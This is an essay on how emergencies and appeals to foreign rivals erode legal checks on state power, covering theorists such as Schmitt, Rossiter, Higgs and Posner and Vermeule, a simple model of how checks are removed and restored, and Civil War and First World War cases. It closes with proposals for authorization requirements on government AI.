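# How Crises and Foreign Rivals Are Used to Remove Legal Checks on State Power, and What This Means for Government AI

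## Legal checks, emergencies and the argument from a rival

A check on state power is a legal rule or institution that can stop a constitutional government, slow it down or expose what it has done. For example, a judge can refuse a search warrant, and a legislature can vote down a war. In wars and other crises, governments often ask to be released from some of these checks, and one reason they give is that an enemy has none. They have asked for this in detention, censorship, wiretapping and the command of nuclear weapons. The same request now comes up over state AI, meaning AI systems that a government uses for force, surveillance, policing or administration.

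Many legal systems plan for crises with emergency powers, which the law gives the executive only while a declared danger lasts. In *What is a State of Emergency*, Brooks gives the usual justification, which is that debate on a new law can take weeks or months, and a government facing an epidemic or an invasion may not have that long. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) explains that in the United States, a presidential declaration activates powers in other statutes that would otherwise have no effect.

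### Four kinds of check

An authorization requirement forbids an act until a named person or body has approved it. Where a building permit is required, for example, the owner may not pour the foundations until the town has approved the plans. According to Jotwell's summary, *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit as an administrative act that allows conduct the law would otherwise prohibit. A wiretap warrant has the same structure. Under the American wiretap statute of 1968, an investigator must tell a judge under oath what offence is at issue, which conversations the tap is meant to capture, how long it will last, and why other methods have failed or would fail.

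Some legal checks let the person who wants an action approve it. Before a covert action (a secret operation abroad), the president must sign a document called a finding, and the law requires a report to the congressional intelligence committees between approval and the start of the operation, according to a Belfer Center memo on Congress and the intelligence agencies. This is a weaker check than a warrant, which a judge must approve.

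An after-the-fact review lets the act go ahead and examines it later. Income tax mostly works this way, with people filing their own returns and the tax office auditing some of them afterwards. The U.S. Supreme Court had to choose between prior approval and later review in *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), which lawyers call the Keith case after the trial judge. Government agents had overheard a man charged with dynamiting a CIA office in Michigan, on wiretaps that the Attorney General had approved but no judge had. The government wanted courts to review such taps only afterwards, and to object only if the Attorney General's decision had been "arbitrary and capricious". The Court rejected this, holding that officials whose job is to investigate and prosecute should not be the sole judges of when to listen in, and that later review would never reach the taps that led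 to no prosecution. The second problem extends well beyond wiretaps, because an act can be reviewed afterwards only if somebody finds out that it took place.

*Shifting the FISA Paradigm* (Harvard Law Review, 2008) argued that ending prior judicial approval of foreign intelligence surveillance could protect civil liberties. One reasonable concern about prior approval is that a judge who hears only the government's side, in secret, may make a search seem legitimate without examining it closely. But without prior approval, protection depends on a later review that someone is able to start, and the Keith opinion shows how hard that is when the target never learns of the tap.

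A flat prohibition forbids an act no matter who approves it. Drunk driving is an example, since no office issues permits for it. The best-known example in international law is Article 2 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984), under which no exceptional circumstances, including war, can justify torture. Such rules are rare. Brooks lists only a few rights that governments may never limit, including freedom from torture and from slavery. Free speech, personal liberty and the right of assembly are not on the list.

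A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The reason for including one, according to the UK Parliament's *Sunset clause*, is that Parliament "should have the chance to decide on its merits again". According to PeaceRep's *COVID-19, Emergency Legislation, and Sunset Clauses*, most of Britain's Coronavirus Act was to expire after two years, with a possible six-month extension, while Ireland's emergency health powers were to lapse on 9 November 2020 unless both houses of parliament voted to keep them. But *Approach with Caution*, an article on these clauses, argues that without effective review they fail to limit state power.

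### Six routes of erosion

A check can lose its force in six ways, and most of them leave its text standing.

*Suspension* means that the government openly sets the check aside. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows this for some rights in an emergency, and Ukraine gave notice in 2015 and again in 2022 that it would use the article. Hungary's coronavirus act of March 2020 went much further. Just Security's *Emergency Powers in the Time of Coronavirus…and Beyond* recounts that the act let the government suspend or abrogate statutes by decree, without another vote in parliament while the crisis lasted.

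*Exemption* means that the rule never covered the case. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The scope of this exemption is unclear because, as a contributor to Verfassungsblog points out, national security and ordinary public security are hard to tell apart in practice.

*Reinterpretation* keeps the words of a rule but gives them a new meaning. The War Powers Resolution of 1973, for example, sets a 60-day limit on "hostilities" that Congress has not authorized, and presidents of both parties have read that word narrowly. The Quaker lobbying group FCNL (2026) lists several of these readings, including that air strikes in Libya under Barack Obama did not amount to hostilities, and that attacks a few days apart were separate short events, each with its own 60-day clock. In 2025 the Trump administration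 held that its strikes on alleged drug boats did not meet the definition either, and did not ask Congress to approve them, the Daily Herald reported. On 1 May 2026 the White House told Congress that the hostilities with Iran had "terminated" with the April ceasefire, so the clock had stopped. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* rejects that reading. Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* also disagrees with it, but less strongly. This difference among lawyers who think the reading is wrong helps explain why reinterpretation is attractive, since it lets a government say that it is obeying the law.

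*Delegation* moves approval to an earlier moment or a lower rank. Biber and Ruhl describe the civilian form, the general permit. An agency grants a specific permit after studying one applicant's plan, whereas a general permit approves a broad category of activity without review of a particular applicant. The military and police counterpart is pre-delegation, in which subordinates receive approval in advance and no one above them decides the individual case. Delegation can be sensible and still have drawbacks. Brooks reports that Ireland's human rights commission accepted that the health minister needed power to make Covid-19 regulations, but concluded that the arrangement had become a "black hole" for human rights concerns.

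*Bypass* means that officials secretly ignore the check. The standard example is the surveillance programme that the US National Security Agency ran after September 2001, which operated outside the system of prior judicial approval that Congress had set up in 1978.

*Neglect* means that nobody enforces the check. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, each house of Congress "shall meet" every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency. One congressman said during the debate that members were deliberately forcing themselves to face the question. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee met on the Iran emergency in two consecutive six-month periods in 1979 and 1980, under its chairman, Frank Church, who had led the committee behind the act. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of any later meeting on ending an emergency until a resolution appeared in the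 House in the 2005–2006 Congress. Congress never repealed the duty but came to read it as an opportunity to vote, so neglect overlaps here with reinterpretation.

The ways of removing a legal check differ in how much persuasion they need. A government can bypass a check without convincing anyone outside a small group, and neglecting one requires no argument. Suspensions and exemptions are public, so a government has to give the legislature, the courts or the voters a reason.

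### The argument from a rival

One such reason is the argument from a rival, the claim that a check must go because an adversary is not bound by one like it. Politicians tend to offer it in a sentence. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The rival is a grave threat.
2. No check like this one binds the rival.
3. The check costs us something that matters against the rival.
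4. No cheaper remedy exists.
5. Therefore the check must go, for now.

A broader version of the argument is as old as the American constitution. Alexander Hamilton wrote that the dangers to nations are infinite and that "no constitutional shackles can wisely be imposed" on the power that must meet them. The version above is easier to examine because it concerns only one check and one adversary, and because different evidence bears on each step.

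The evidence for the gravity of a threat is the rival's capabilities, its past conduct and whatever is known of its intentions. The public can test some of this evidence. In the Keith case, the government published a count of 1,562 bombing incidents in the first half of 1971, most of them involving government-related facilities. The defendants replied that the count included many frivolous incidents and attacks on other targets. The gravity of a new threat is harder to judge because people rate a risk as more serious when it is dreaded and poorly understood, whatever its probability, as Just Security notes in its article on the pandemic. A secret weapon in a hostile country is likely to be both dreaded and poorly understood.

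Whether the rival is unbound depends on its laws, its orders and above all its practice. If the rival is an autocracy, a general presumption that it is unbound is easy to support. During the pandemic, 54 percent of democracies declared an emergency, against 33 percent of autocracies, which Just Security attributes to autocracies already having the powers a declaration would grant. But the argument depends on whether the rival lacks the particular check in question. A state with no independent courts may still require a senior officer to approve every missile launch, because its leaders fear their own commanders. Outsiders can read the rival's published law, but it takes intelligence services to find out how its forces behave, and the public usually sees only what officials choose to release.

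The argument from a rival depends mostly on the claim that legal checks hinder the state. If a check doesn't hinder the state, it makes no difference that the rival has none. How much the rival's freedom matters also depends on the check. In combat, an opponent who fires without waiting for approval may get the first shot, so the difference in rules can itself do harm. But a warrant to read one's own citizens' messages takes the same time to get whatever the law is in the rival's country.

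In the Keith case, the government had to spell out its objections to prior judicial review. It argued that review would obstruct the president in protecting the country, that judges lacked the knowledge to weigh "complex and subtle factors", and that each application would let a clerk, a stenographer and perhaps a bailiff in on the secret, any of whom might leak it. The U.S. Supreme Court granted that the government's position had "pragmatic force" but found that it did not justify a complete exemption from review. The Court also accepted a milder argument, similar to the argument from a rival, that the government should not deny itself techniques that others use against it, provided that it uses them prudently and lawfully. The justices thus let the government use its adversaries' techniques but still required a warrant. The case involved no foreign power, and the Court expressly left surveillance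 of foreign powers undecided.

Better evidence of how much a legal check hinders the government would be records of how long approvals took, how many came too late, and which operations failed for lack of one. The executive holds these records and commonly keeps them secret. The public therefore usually has to rely on the officials who are asking to be freed from the check, both for how freely the rival can act and for how much the check hinders their own government.

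Outsiders are better placed to question the claim that no less drastic measure would work, because the answer depends partly on how the law is designed. If the problem is delay, the law can provide a faster approver or an emergency window. The 1968 wiretap statute already had such a window for emergencies involving conspiracies that threatened national security. Agents could start listening at once if they applied to a judge within 48 hours, and if the judge refused, the tap counted as a violation. If the problem is leaks, fewer people can handle the file. Lawyers call this step the test of necessity and proportionality, under which a government may limit a right no further and no longer than the danger requires. An outsider can propose such remedies without access to secrets, but showing that they would work requires knowing where the legal check causes the problem.

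Nobody can test a promise to remove a check only "for now" on the day it is made, but a fixed end date and a body able to enforce it make the promise more credible. Past emergencies give reason to doubt such promises. When the US Senate set up a committee in the early 1970s to study the one emergency it knew of, which Harry Truman had declared in 1950 over "communist imperialism", the committee found four in force. The emergency over Iran dates from November 1979, and the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* records its latest renewal in November 2025. However, the Iran declaration concerns the blocking of Iranian government property, and an emergency can stay open for decades without much effect on anyone's liberties. Whether governments give up only some of the powers they gain in a crisis, a pattern known as the ratchet, is a separate and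 contested question.

### What an authorization requirement on state AI could be

An authorization requirement for state AI would bar a system from taking a certain kind of action until a named person or body has approved it.

In the use of force, an AI system might find a target, follow it and recommend a strike, while the weapon stays locked until a named officer approves. The officer might approve one strike on one vehicle, or any strike on vehicles of that type in a particular valley until midnight. A human approves in both cases, but the wider the category, the closer the rule comes to pre-delegation.

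A second rule would require a warrant before an AI search of citizens' messages. Wiretapping used to be limited by staffing as well as by law, because somebody had to listen. In 1970, American judges authorized 597 intercepts under the 1968 statute and its state counterparts. The average intercept took in 44 people and 655 conversations, fewer than half of them incriminating. A language model can read far more than any team of listeners can hear, so the warrant would have to provide the limit that a shortage of staff once did. The drafters would also have to define when a search begins. If it begins only when an officer opens the results, the system could read everyone's messages without a warrant, and the government could claim that it had searched nobody.

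The remaining example is a system with the legal check built in. Before carrying out an order, it checks for proof that the right person has authorized the action, such as a digital signature from a judge or a commander, and does nothing without it. The Convention against Torture sets a similar rule for people, under which an order from a superior does not justify torture. But the convention is usually applied after someone has obeyed and the harm is done, whereas this system would not carry out the act. It would also apply the same rule to a minister as to a sergeant. Much depends on who keeps the list of valid approvers and who may alter the software, because anyone who controls either could remove the requirement without changing the law.

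## Theories of why crises remove checks and whether the checks return

A government that asks to temporarily suspend a legal check implies that it will accept the check again once the danger has passed. Political theorists and lawyers have disagreed for about a century about whether law can restrain a state in serious danger at all, and about what, if anything, makes officials give back the powers they gain.

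### Whether law can govern an emergency

The German jurist Carl Schmitt gave the most radical answer in *Political Theology* (1922), eleven years before he joined the Nazi Party. The book begins by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, meaning a danger so extreme that the ordinary legal order cannot deal with it. Schmitt argued that a legal rule attaches a consequence to a type of situation, so it works only while events stay regular enough for its drafters to have foreseen them. Nobody can list in advance every danger to a state or what it will take to meet each one. Someone therefore has to decide that normal conditions have ended and what to do about it, and no rule can determine that decision. On this view, whoever decides holds the highest power in the state, whatever the constitution provides about courts and parliaments.

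If Schmitt was right, checks will fail in the very emergencies people want them for, and will return only if the person who set them aside chooses to restore them. German history seemed to support his view. Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president take emergency measures and suspend seven basic rights, but it also let parliament demand that he withdraw the measures. When parliament did so in July 1930, over taxes and spending that the government had imposed by decree, President Hindenburg dissolved it and issued a new decree. In February 1933, the day after the Reichstag fire, he signed another decree, which cited a Communist threat and suspended free speech, free assembly and the privacy of letters and telephone calls. It stayed in force until the Nazi state fell in 1945.

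But Schmitt's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. Even if nobody can foresee what an emergency will require, a constitution can settle who may declare one, how long the declaration lasts and who reviews the measures. The U.S. Constitution allows the suspension of habeas corpus (a prisoner's right to have a court examine the detention) only in rebellion or invasion, and the clause appears in the article on Congress. The Weimar Republic failed partly because its president could both rule by decree and dissolve the parliament that might overrule him, a fault other constitutions can avoid.

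The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter drew a more hopeful lesson from some of the same history. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) he studied ancient Rome and the emergency governments of Germany, France, Britain and the United States. His model was the Roman dictator, whom a consul appointed at the Senate's request to deal with a particular danger, and who had to step down within six months. Rossiter thought a democracy could likewise concentrate power in a crisis and take it back afterwards, and he listed eleven conditions for doing so safely. His conditions included that the people who will use the powers must not decide whether an emergency exists or has ended, and that the government must provide at the start for ending the arrangement. Officials may set aside no more rights and procedures than the crisis demands, someone must answer for everything they do, and the old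 order must return as completely as possible.

Checks should then return where these conditions hold, and may not where they fail, as in Weimar. The conditions are hard to enforce because they depend on legislatures and courts, which an emergency weakens. Rossiter did not expect much from American judges in wartime, writing that "the Court, too, likes to win wars". *National Emergency and the Erosion of Private Property Rights* (Higgs and Twight, 1987) quotes the line approvingly. Legislators can also lose interest, as Congress did with its duty to consider every six months whether to end each emergency. Near the end of his book, Rossiter warned that devices he had described as temporary had become lasting peacetime institutions in some countries, and might do so in all of them.

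### A rivalry that does not end

Rossiter's scheme works best for a crisis with a clear end. Harold Lasswell, another American political scientist, considered a danger that continues indefinitely in "The Garrison State", a January 1941 article. Air power had exposed whole populations to attack, making factories and households part of a country's defences. Lasswell reasoned that if people expect war all the time, they will defer to those who know how to fight it, whom he called specialists on violence. These soldiers would learn the skills of managers and propagandists to run the economy and keep up morale, and they would displace business people and politicians at the top of society. Elections and legislatures would fall out of use or become ceremonies. Lasswell offered this as a possible future that scholars could test against events, not as a firm forecast.

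In a garrison state, officials can cite a foreign rival indefinitely to justify removing legal checks. They don't have to prolong the emergency dishonestly, because the rival is still there.

The Cold War put the United States in such a rivalry for more than forty years, and both sides had nuclear weapons. *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), by the Princeton political scientist Aaron Friedberg, credits American institutions and the ideas behind them with preventing a garrison state. Power was divided, so groups that disliked high taxes, conscription or industrial planning had many places to block them, and they could appeal to a widespread distrust of central government. Congress rejected universal military training, the government came to buy most of its weapons from private firms, and conscription ended in 1973. Presidents adapted their strategy to what the country would accept,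 for example by relying on nuclear weapons instead of a larger army. Friedberg also argued that these limits helped the United States in a long contest by sparing its economy burdens that the Soviet economy bore. If so, a check can hinder a country against its rival in a given month without hindering it over several decades.

Friedberg's evidence mostly concerns money, soldiers and industry. A government can leave factories in private hands and still read its citizens' mail, so his history is a weaker guide to secrecy and surveillance. Limits on the state's growth also do not show that the growth was reversed. Higgs and Twight count the 1948 draft law, which carried conscription into peacetime, among the lasting effects of the Second World War. Ending the draft took another 25 years and an unpopular war in Vietnam.

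### Higgs's ratchet

Robert Higgs, a libertarian economic historian, centred his theory on this incomplete return. *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs 2009) divides the course of a crisis into five phases: pre-crisis normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and post-crisis normality.

Before a crisis, nearly every important proposal has organized opponents, who are usually strong enough to block or weaken it. Its backers use the delay to refine their plans and get the public used to them.

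Expansion begins when frightened people demand that the government "do something", usually without a definite idea of what. Officials and interest groups bring out plans they already had, and each interest group drops its objections to what the others want. Higgs describes the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 as mostly provisions that the Justice Department had long sought. The hurry favours the president because nobody else has much time to examine anything. The government also puts more people under surveillance in the name of finding spies or saboteurs, and some who might have organized against the emergency measures keep quiet.

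In the maturity phase, officials try to make the new programmes work and defend their budgets, while the public adapts. Higgs recalls that the young men he knew in the 1950s thought of the draft much as they thought of being hit by a drunk driver, as a bad thing that sometimes happened, and did not protest against it.

Retrenchment comes when the danger fades and people expect the measures to end. Many do, but by then a programme may have an agency that runs it, legislators who oversee it and private firms that profit from it, all of whom would lose if it were abolished. Higgs thinks that people fight harder to keep a benefit than to win it, so these groups look for a new threat or a new task. The War Finance Corporation, which had steered capital to American industry during the First World War, moved on to financing exports to Europe. The Emergency Fleet Corporation, which had built merchant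 ships for the war, became a government shipping line.

After the crisis, some of the agencies, statutes and court rulings remain, and the public is readier to turn to the government next time. The state is larger than it was before the crisis, and larger than it would have been if it had kept growing at its old pace. Higgs needs the second comparison because the state was already growing.

Higgs ranks the gains an opportunist can make in a crisis, from weakest to strongest: new personnel, new policies, new agencies, new statutes and new court decisions, especially those of the Supreme Court. By that ranking, weakening a check by reinterpreting the law would be among the hardest kinds of erosion to reverse once a court has endorsed the new reading.

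The American record in Higgs and Twight is more mixed than the image of a ratchet suggests. During the First World War the federal government took over the railways, ocean shipping, telephones and telegraphs, and fixed the prices of dozens of commodities. Most of the private rights it had suppressed came back after the war. But in 1933 the Roosevelt administration revived parts of the wartime labour policy to fight a depression, an emergency with no foreign enemy. So a power can lapse and still leave a precedent that makes the next removal of checks easier.

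One weakness of Higgs's theory as an account of checks is that it tracks an index combining the government's size, scope and power. A state-owned shipping line raises that index without removing any check on the state. Higgs also makes the ratchet depend on a public that looks to the government first when something goes wrong. A public more suspicious of government should produce a weaker ratchet, which fits Friedberg's account of the Cold War fairly well.

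### The case for deference to the executive

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the ratchet theory and defend judges who defer to presidents in wartime. *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003) contrasts two positions. Under accommodation, which they favour, courts relax constitutional limits during an emergency. Under strict enforcement, the rules stay the same, although the emergency may give the government a stronger justification under them.

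Posner and Vermeule's case starts from a trade-off between security and liberty, which *Security and Liberty* (Vermeule, 2014) describes as a frontier. A government can improve both if its policy lies below the frontier, but on the frontier, more of one means less of the other. A serious threat makes extra security worth more, so a government that had the balance right before the threat should now give up some liberty. Their main illustration is the attacks of September 2001. *Emergencies and Political Change* (Posner and Vermeule, 2004) points out that airline security had assumed that hijackers did not want to die and could not fly the aircraft. The attacks disproved both assumptions, and stricter procedures now promised to save thousands of lives rather than hundreds. People could support these procedures because they had reweighed the costs and benefits, without any panic.

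Posner and Vermeule think the executive should balance security against liberty in an emergency, because it knows more about the threat than judges do and can act faster. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that judges should not second-guess security policy or interfere with it on constitutional grounds. They accept that deference lets the executive violate rights, but they think some violations become tolerable when the stakes are higher, and that courts would do worse. Their article *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* argues that democratic politics is no more likely to fail in an emergency than at other times, and that courts are less able to correct its failures during an emergency.

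Civil libertarians often argue that frightened people make bad laws. Posner and Vermeule reply that a panicking public would have to set aside its fear to restrain itself, and they found little evidence that constitutions can make it do so. Fear can also be useful, since it may draw attention to a neglected danger.

Posner and Vermeule argue that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism that would let executive power rise but stop it from falling. The theory also assumes, implausibly in their view, that people consent to emergency changes without seeing where they lead. They say technology and demography explain the long growth of executive power better than a series of emergencies does, and that ratchet theorists overlook the growth of individual rights. They add that a ratchet may do good. The American Civil War brought emancipation, the Great Depression brought social security, and governments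 often extend the vote during or after wars because soldiers have an unanswerable claim to it. On this account, a judge who assumed that emergency measures were probably bad would have obstructed some of the best changes in American history.

### Replies to Posner and Vermeule

The trade-off is hard to deny, and Vermeule thinks both sides should accept it as common ground. But if a warrant requirement was causing no harmful delay, a government that abolishes it reduces liberty without gaining security. The third premise of the argument from a rival is that a particular check reduces security, and a general curve relating security to liberty is not evidence for that.

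Cole (2008), in *No Reason to Believe*, objects to letting the executive strike the balance between security and liberty. He argues that because people rely on the executive to keep them safe, they should doubt that it will give liberty enough weight. Better information about the threat would not correct this bias. Huq (2007), in *Foolish Deference*, also questions the executive's competence, contrasting the Bush administration's claims about itself with the mounting evidence of its negligence and malfeasance. Posner and Vermeule could answer that judges might still do worse, but comparing the two requires evidence about both institutions, and wartime secrecy makes the executive's mistakes hard to count.

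Courts could also make their deference conditional. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, recommends that they stop deferring whenever they have reason to believe that officials are lying about an emergency or have grossly exaggerated it. Judges would then have to examine the facts behind the claim, including whether the rival is a grave threat. The essay holds that such scrutiny matters even more when the government invokes national security, but courts will find the facts hardest to get in those cases.

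Higgs and Twight had already proposed several mechanisms by which emergency powers could persist in 1987. Officials learn during an emergency how to run their controls more smoothly. Limited controls that don't lead to tyranny discredit the people who warned that any control would. Many people also build successful careers under the new system and come to like it. Just Security adds that officials get used to working with fewer restraints, and that each government takes the powers of the last emergency as its starting point for the next. These accounts don't prove that powers persist, but they do make Posner and Vermeule's objection that the theory lacks a mechanism too strong as stated. Their rival explanation, that technology and demography caused the growth in state power, is harder to dismiss. Statistical tests of timing could help more than theory to separate the two explanations, since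 a ratchet should produce jumps in crises followed by incomplete falls, while slow social change should produce a steadier rise.

The list of good wartime reforms also creates a problem for *Accommodating Emergencies*. Votes for women and social security outlasted the emergencies that helped produce them, so emergencies can evidently leave lasting changes. Posner and Vermeule might fairly answer that these reforms lasted because voters liked them. That means a check's absence for decades doesn't by itself show that something has gone wrong. Citizens may no longer want the check, or they may want it and be unable to get it back.

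### Breaking the law openly

Accommodation and strict enforcement both keep the government's response to a crisis within the law. Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, proposes that officials who face an extreme danger may sometimes have to act outside the law, while the law itself stays unchanged. An official who believes that the country's safety requires breaking a legal rule would do so, admit it publicly and ask for ratification afterwards. The public or its representatives may approve, for example by passing a law that protects the official from liability, or they may refuse and leave the official to face the consequences. Gross relies on officials' uncertainty about the outcome to deter them from breaking the law lightly.

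Thomas Jefferson did something similar in 1807, after a British warship fired on the American frigate *Chesapeake* while Congress was away. He ordered military supplies for which Congress had appropriated no money. When Congress met in October, he told it what he had done, and it approved the spending.

This proposal is attractive because an official who admits to breaking the law leaves its meaning unchanged. If a court instead stretches the law to find an emergency measure lawful, the next government inherits the new reading. In effect, Gross lets officials replace an authorization requirement with after-the-fact review, in which the public is the judge and the official carries the risk.

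However, an official who breaks the law can usually keep quiet about it, and the duty of candour does nothing to expose one who does. The public may also ratify a measure while people are still afraid, or when it has harmed only an unpopular minority. If the public approves every time, officials can count on approval and are no longer deterred. James Madison had a related worry about constitutional barriers that a threatened nation would be bound to break. In a passage that Just Security quotes, he wrote that each necessary usurpation is the germ of "unnecessary and multiplied repetitions". If Madison was right, political precedents spread much as legal ones do, and a president who breaks the law with wide public approval encourages the next one to do the same. Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, would instead keep emergency powers inside the law and require a larger legislative majority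 for each renewal.

### A model of removal and restoration

A small model helps to locate the disagreement over the ratchet. Suppose that a check is either in force or removed. In each period, say a year, the government removes a check that is in force with probability *a*, and restores a removed check with probability *b*. Let *p* be the share of time that the check is in force over the long run. Removals and restorations must then balance, so that *a* × *p* = *b* × (1 − *p*), which gives

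*p* = *b* / (*a* + *b*).

All the numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

| Chance of removal per year (*a*) | Chance of restoration per year (*b*) | Average length of a removal | Long-run share of time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.3 years | 75% |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 3.3 years | 60% |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 20 years | 33% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 years | 50% |
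| 0.10 | 0 | permanent | 0% |

Posner and Vermeule want judges to let crises remove checks, and Higgs would agree that crises do remove them. The ratchet dispute is therefore mainly about *b*, the yearly chance that a removed check returns. If ordinary politics restores checks within a few years, they are in force most of the time even when crises are common, but if officials and their allies can usually keep the power they gained, the same crises leave the check off for most of the century. With *a*, the yearly chance of removal, at 0.10, a fall in *b* from 0.30 to 0.05 cuts the share of time in force from 75 to 33 percent. If *b* stayed at 0.05, getting back to 75 percent would require the country to lose the check only once in every sixty years of its operation, instead of once in every ten.

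The bottom row is a perfect ratchet, in which no removed check ever returns. Higgs makes a weaker claim, since his retrenchment phase restores some of what was lost. The model also leaves out checks that return in a weaker form, and it treats *a* as fixed, although a precedent from one crisis may make removal more likely in the next.

It also assumes that *b* stays the same however long the check has been off. That assumption fails if the government can use the powers it has gained to block restoration. Suppose that in every year without the check there is also a 2 percent chance, again an invented figure, that the government makes restoration permanently impossible. The long-run share of time in force is then zero, even when restoration is usually quick, but *a* and *b* still affect how long the permanent loss takes. With *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.30, one removal in sixteen becomes permanent,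 and the average wait for a permanent loss is 210 years. With *b* = 0.05, two removals in seven become permanent, and the average wait is 85 years. Preventing removals matters more when they can become permanent. With *b* = 0.30, halving *a* to 0.05 lengthens the average wait from 210 years to 370.

Whether a government can realistically block the return of checks depends on which powers it gains. Control over the price of wheat does little to stop voters from demanding a free market again. Power over elections, courts, the press or the surveillance of opponents is more dangerous because it lets the government interfere with the means by which people restore checks. Hindenburg's dissolution of parliament in 1930 is one example. Hungary's coronavirus act of 2020 came close to being another. According to Just Security, the act allowed rule by decree, cancelled elections until the crisis was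 over and made it a crime to publish distorted facts that interfered with protecting the public, and the government used its new powers to close the ordinary courts. However, no general election was due until 2022, and parliament repealed the act in June 2020, though a companion law gave the government a new basis for ruling by decree in a health emergency.

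## Detention and speech restrictions in wartime

Detention without trial and the punishment of speech are good cases for studying whether wartime restrictions outlast the war, because governments used both in wars that ended long ago. Historians can date the end of each restriction, and in some cases they have read records of what officials knew when imposing it.

### The American Civil War

A writ of habeas corpus requires a jailer to bring a prisoner to court and justify the detention. If the jailer can't justify it, the judge frees the prisoner. The writ prevents a government from locking people up without ever charging them, though the judge does not rule on whether the prisoner is guilty.

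In April 1861 Washington was in real danger. A crowd in Baltimore attacked Union soldiers on their way to the capital, Marylanders burned railway bridges that the next regiments needed, and Virginia, across the river, was leaving the Union. On 27 April, while Congress was out of session, Abraham Lincoln authorized his commanding general to suspend the writ of habeas corpus along the route from Philadelphia to Washington.

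Four weeks later soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland farmer and militia officer suspected of burning bridges, and held him in Fort McHenry. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the general in charge to bring Merryman to court. The general refused, citing the president's authority. Taney sent a marshal to seize the general for contempt, but the marshal could not get past the gate. In *Ex parte Merryman*, Taney held that only Congress could suspend the writ, and he had the opinion sent to Lincoln, who did not comply. In July the army handed Merryman over to the civilian authorities on a charge of treason, but prosecutors never tried him.

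Lincoln defended his suspension of habeas corpus in a message to Congress on 4 July 1861. He asked whether all the laws but one should go unexecuted "lest that one be violated", but he also denied having violated any. The Constitution does not specify which branch may suspend the writ, and he thought its drafters could not have intended a rebellion to go unchecked until Congress could meet. He therefore suspended the writ openly and justified doing so by reinterpreting the Constitution. Except for his claim that this was legal, Lincoln came close to what Gross recommends, since he acted in public and left Congress to judge.

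Two years later Lincoln made the argument from a rival in a public letter to a group of New York Democrats. He wrote that the rebels had counted on their own "unrestricted effort" to destroy the Constitution while the same Constitution restrained the government from stopping them. But the Confederacy had copied the habeas corpus clause into its own constitution, and its president, Jefferson Davis, had to ask his congress for the power to suspend the writ. The congress granted it three times for limited periods and let it lapse in August 1864. Lincoln was therefore wrong that the rebels were unrestricted, at least on habeas corpus.

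During the Civil War, Congress authorized the suspension of habeas corpus in March 1863, with conditions. The administration had to give judges lists of its prisoners in states where the federal courts were working, and a judge could order a prisoner's release if a grand jury finished its session without indicting him. Officials supplied only partial lists. The historian Mark Neely, in *The Fate of Liberty* (1991), found records of more than 14,000 military arrests of civilians, compared with an older estimate of 38,000. Many of those arrested were smugglers, blockade-runners or residents of the Confederacy and the border states, and relatively few were northern critics of the war.

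In 1864 a military commission convicted Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana lawyer and northern critic, of conspiring against the Union and sentenced him to hang, although Indiana's civilian courts were open. The Supreme Court unanimously ordered his release in 1866. Five of the nine justices also held that even Congress could not authorize military trials of civilians where the civilian courts were open. They admitted that "the temper of the times" had not allowed calm deliberation during the rebellion. By then the fighting had been over for a year, and President Andrew Johnson had restored habeas corpus in most of the North in December 1865. Milligan sued the officers responsible, and a jury awarded him five dollars in damages.

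### The First World War

The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech or of the press, but in 1917 judges had not yet given it much force. That year Woodrow Wilson told Congress that Germany had filled the country with spies. He had some grounds for alarm, since German agents had blown up a munitions depot in New York harbour in 1916. The Espionage Act of June 1917 covered spying, but it also set prison terms of up to 20 years for wilfully causing disloyalty in the armed forces or obstructing recruitment in wartime. The Sedition Act of May 1918 outlawed "disloyal, profane, scurrilous, or abusive" language about the government, the Constitution, the flag or the uniform.

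Federal prosecutors brought about 2,000 cases under the two acts and won about 1,000 convictions. Most defendants had spoken or written against the war or the draft. Eugene Debs, who had run for president four times as a Socialist, was sentenced to ten years in prison for a speech in Ohio.

Courts weakened the First Amendment's protections mainly by reinterpreting them. Many trial judges told juries they could convict a speaker whose words merely tended to discourage recruits. In *Schenck v. United States*, decided in March 1919, four months after the armistice, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had mailed leaflets against the draft. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the government could punish words that created a "clear and present danger", and that a country at war need not tolerate everything people may say in peacetime. A week later the justices unanimously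 upheld Debs's sentence.

Some legislators and judges resisted. Congress refused Wilson the power to censor newspapers, which he had asked for in the espionage bill. In New York, Judge Learned Hand ruled that the Espionage Act covered only direct incitement to break the law, but an appeals court reversed him. Holmes changed course in November 1919, dissenting with Justice Louis Brandeis when the Court upheld long sentences for several Russian immigrants who had thrown leaflets from a window.

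Congress repealed the Sedition Act in the winter of 1920–21. President Warren Harding freed Debs at Christmas 1921, and his successor released the last of these prisoners two years later. The Espionage Act is still law, and prosecutors now use it mostly against people who leak or mishandle secrets. It still bans obstructing recruitment in wartime, but since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) the government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Congress repealed the harsher statute in less than three years, but the Supreme Court took fifty to abandon the reading of the First Amendment that had sustained it. This fits Higgs's view that court decisions are the state's most durable gains from a crisis.

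### The removal of Japanese Americans

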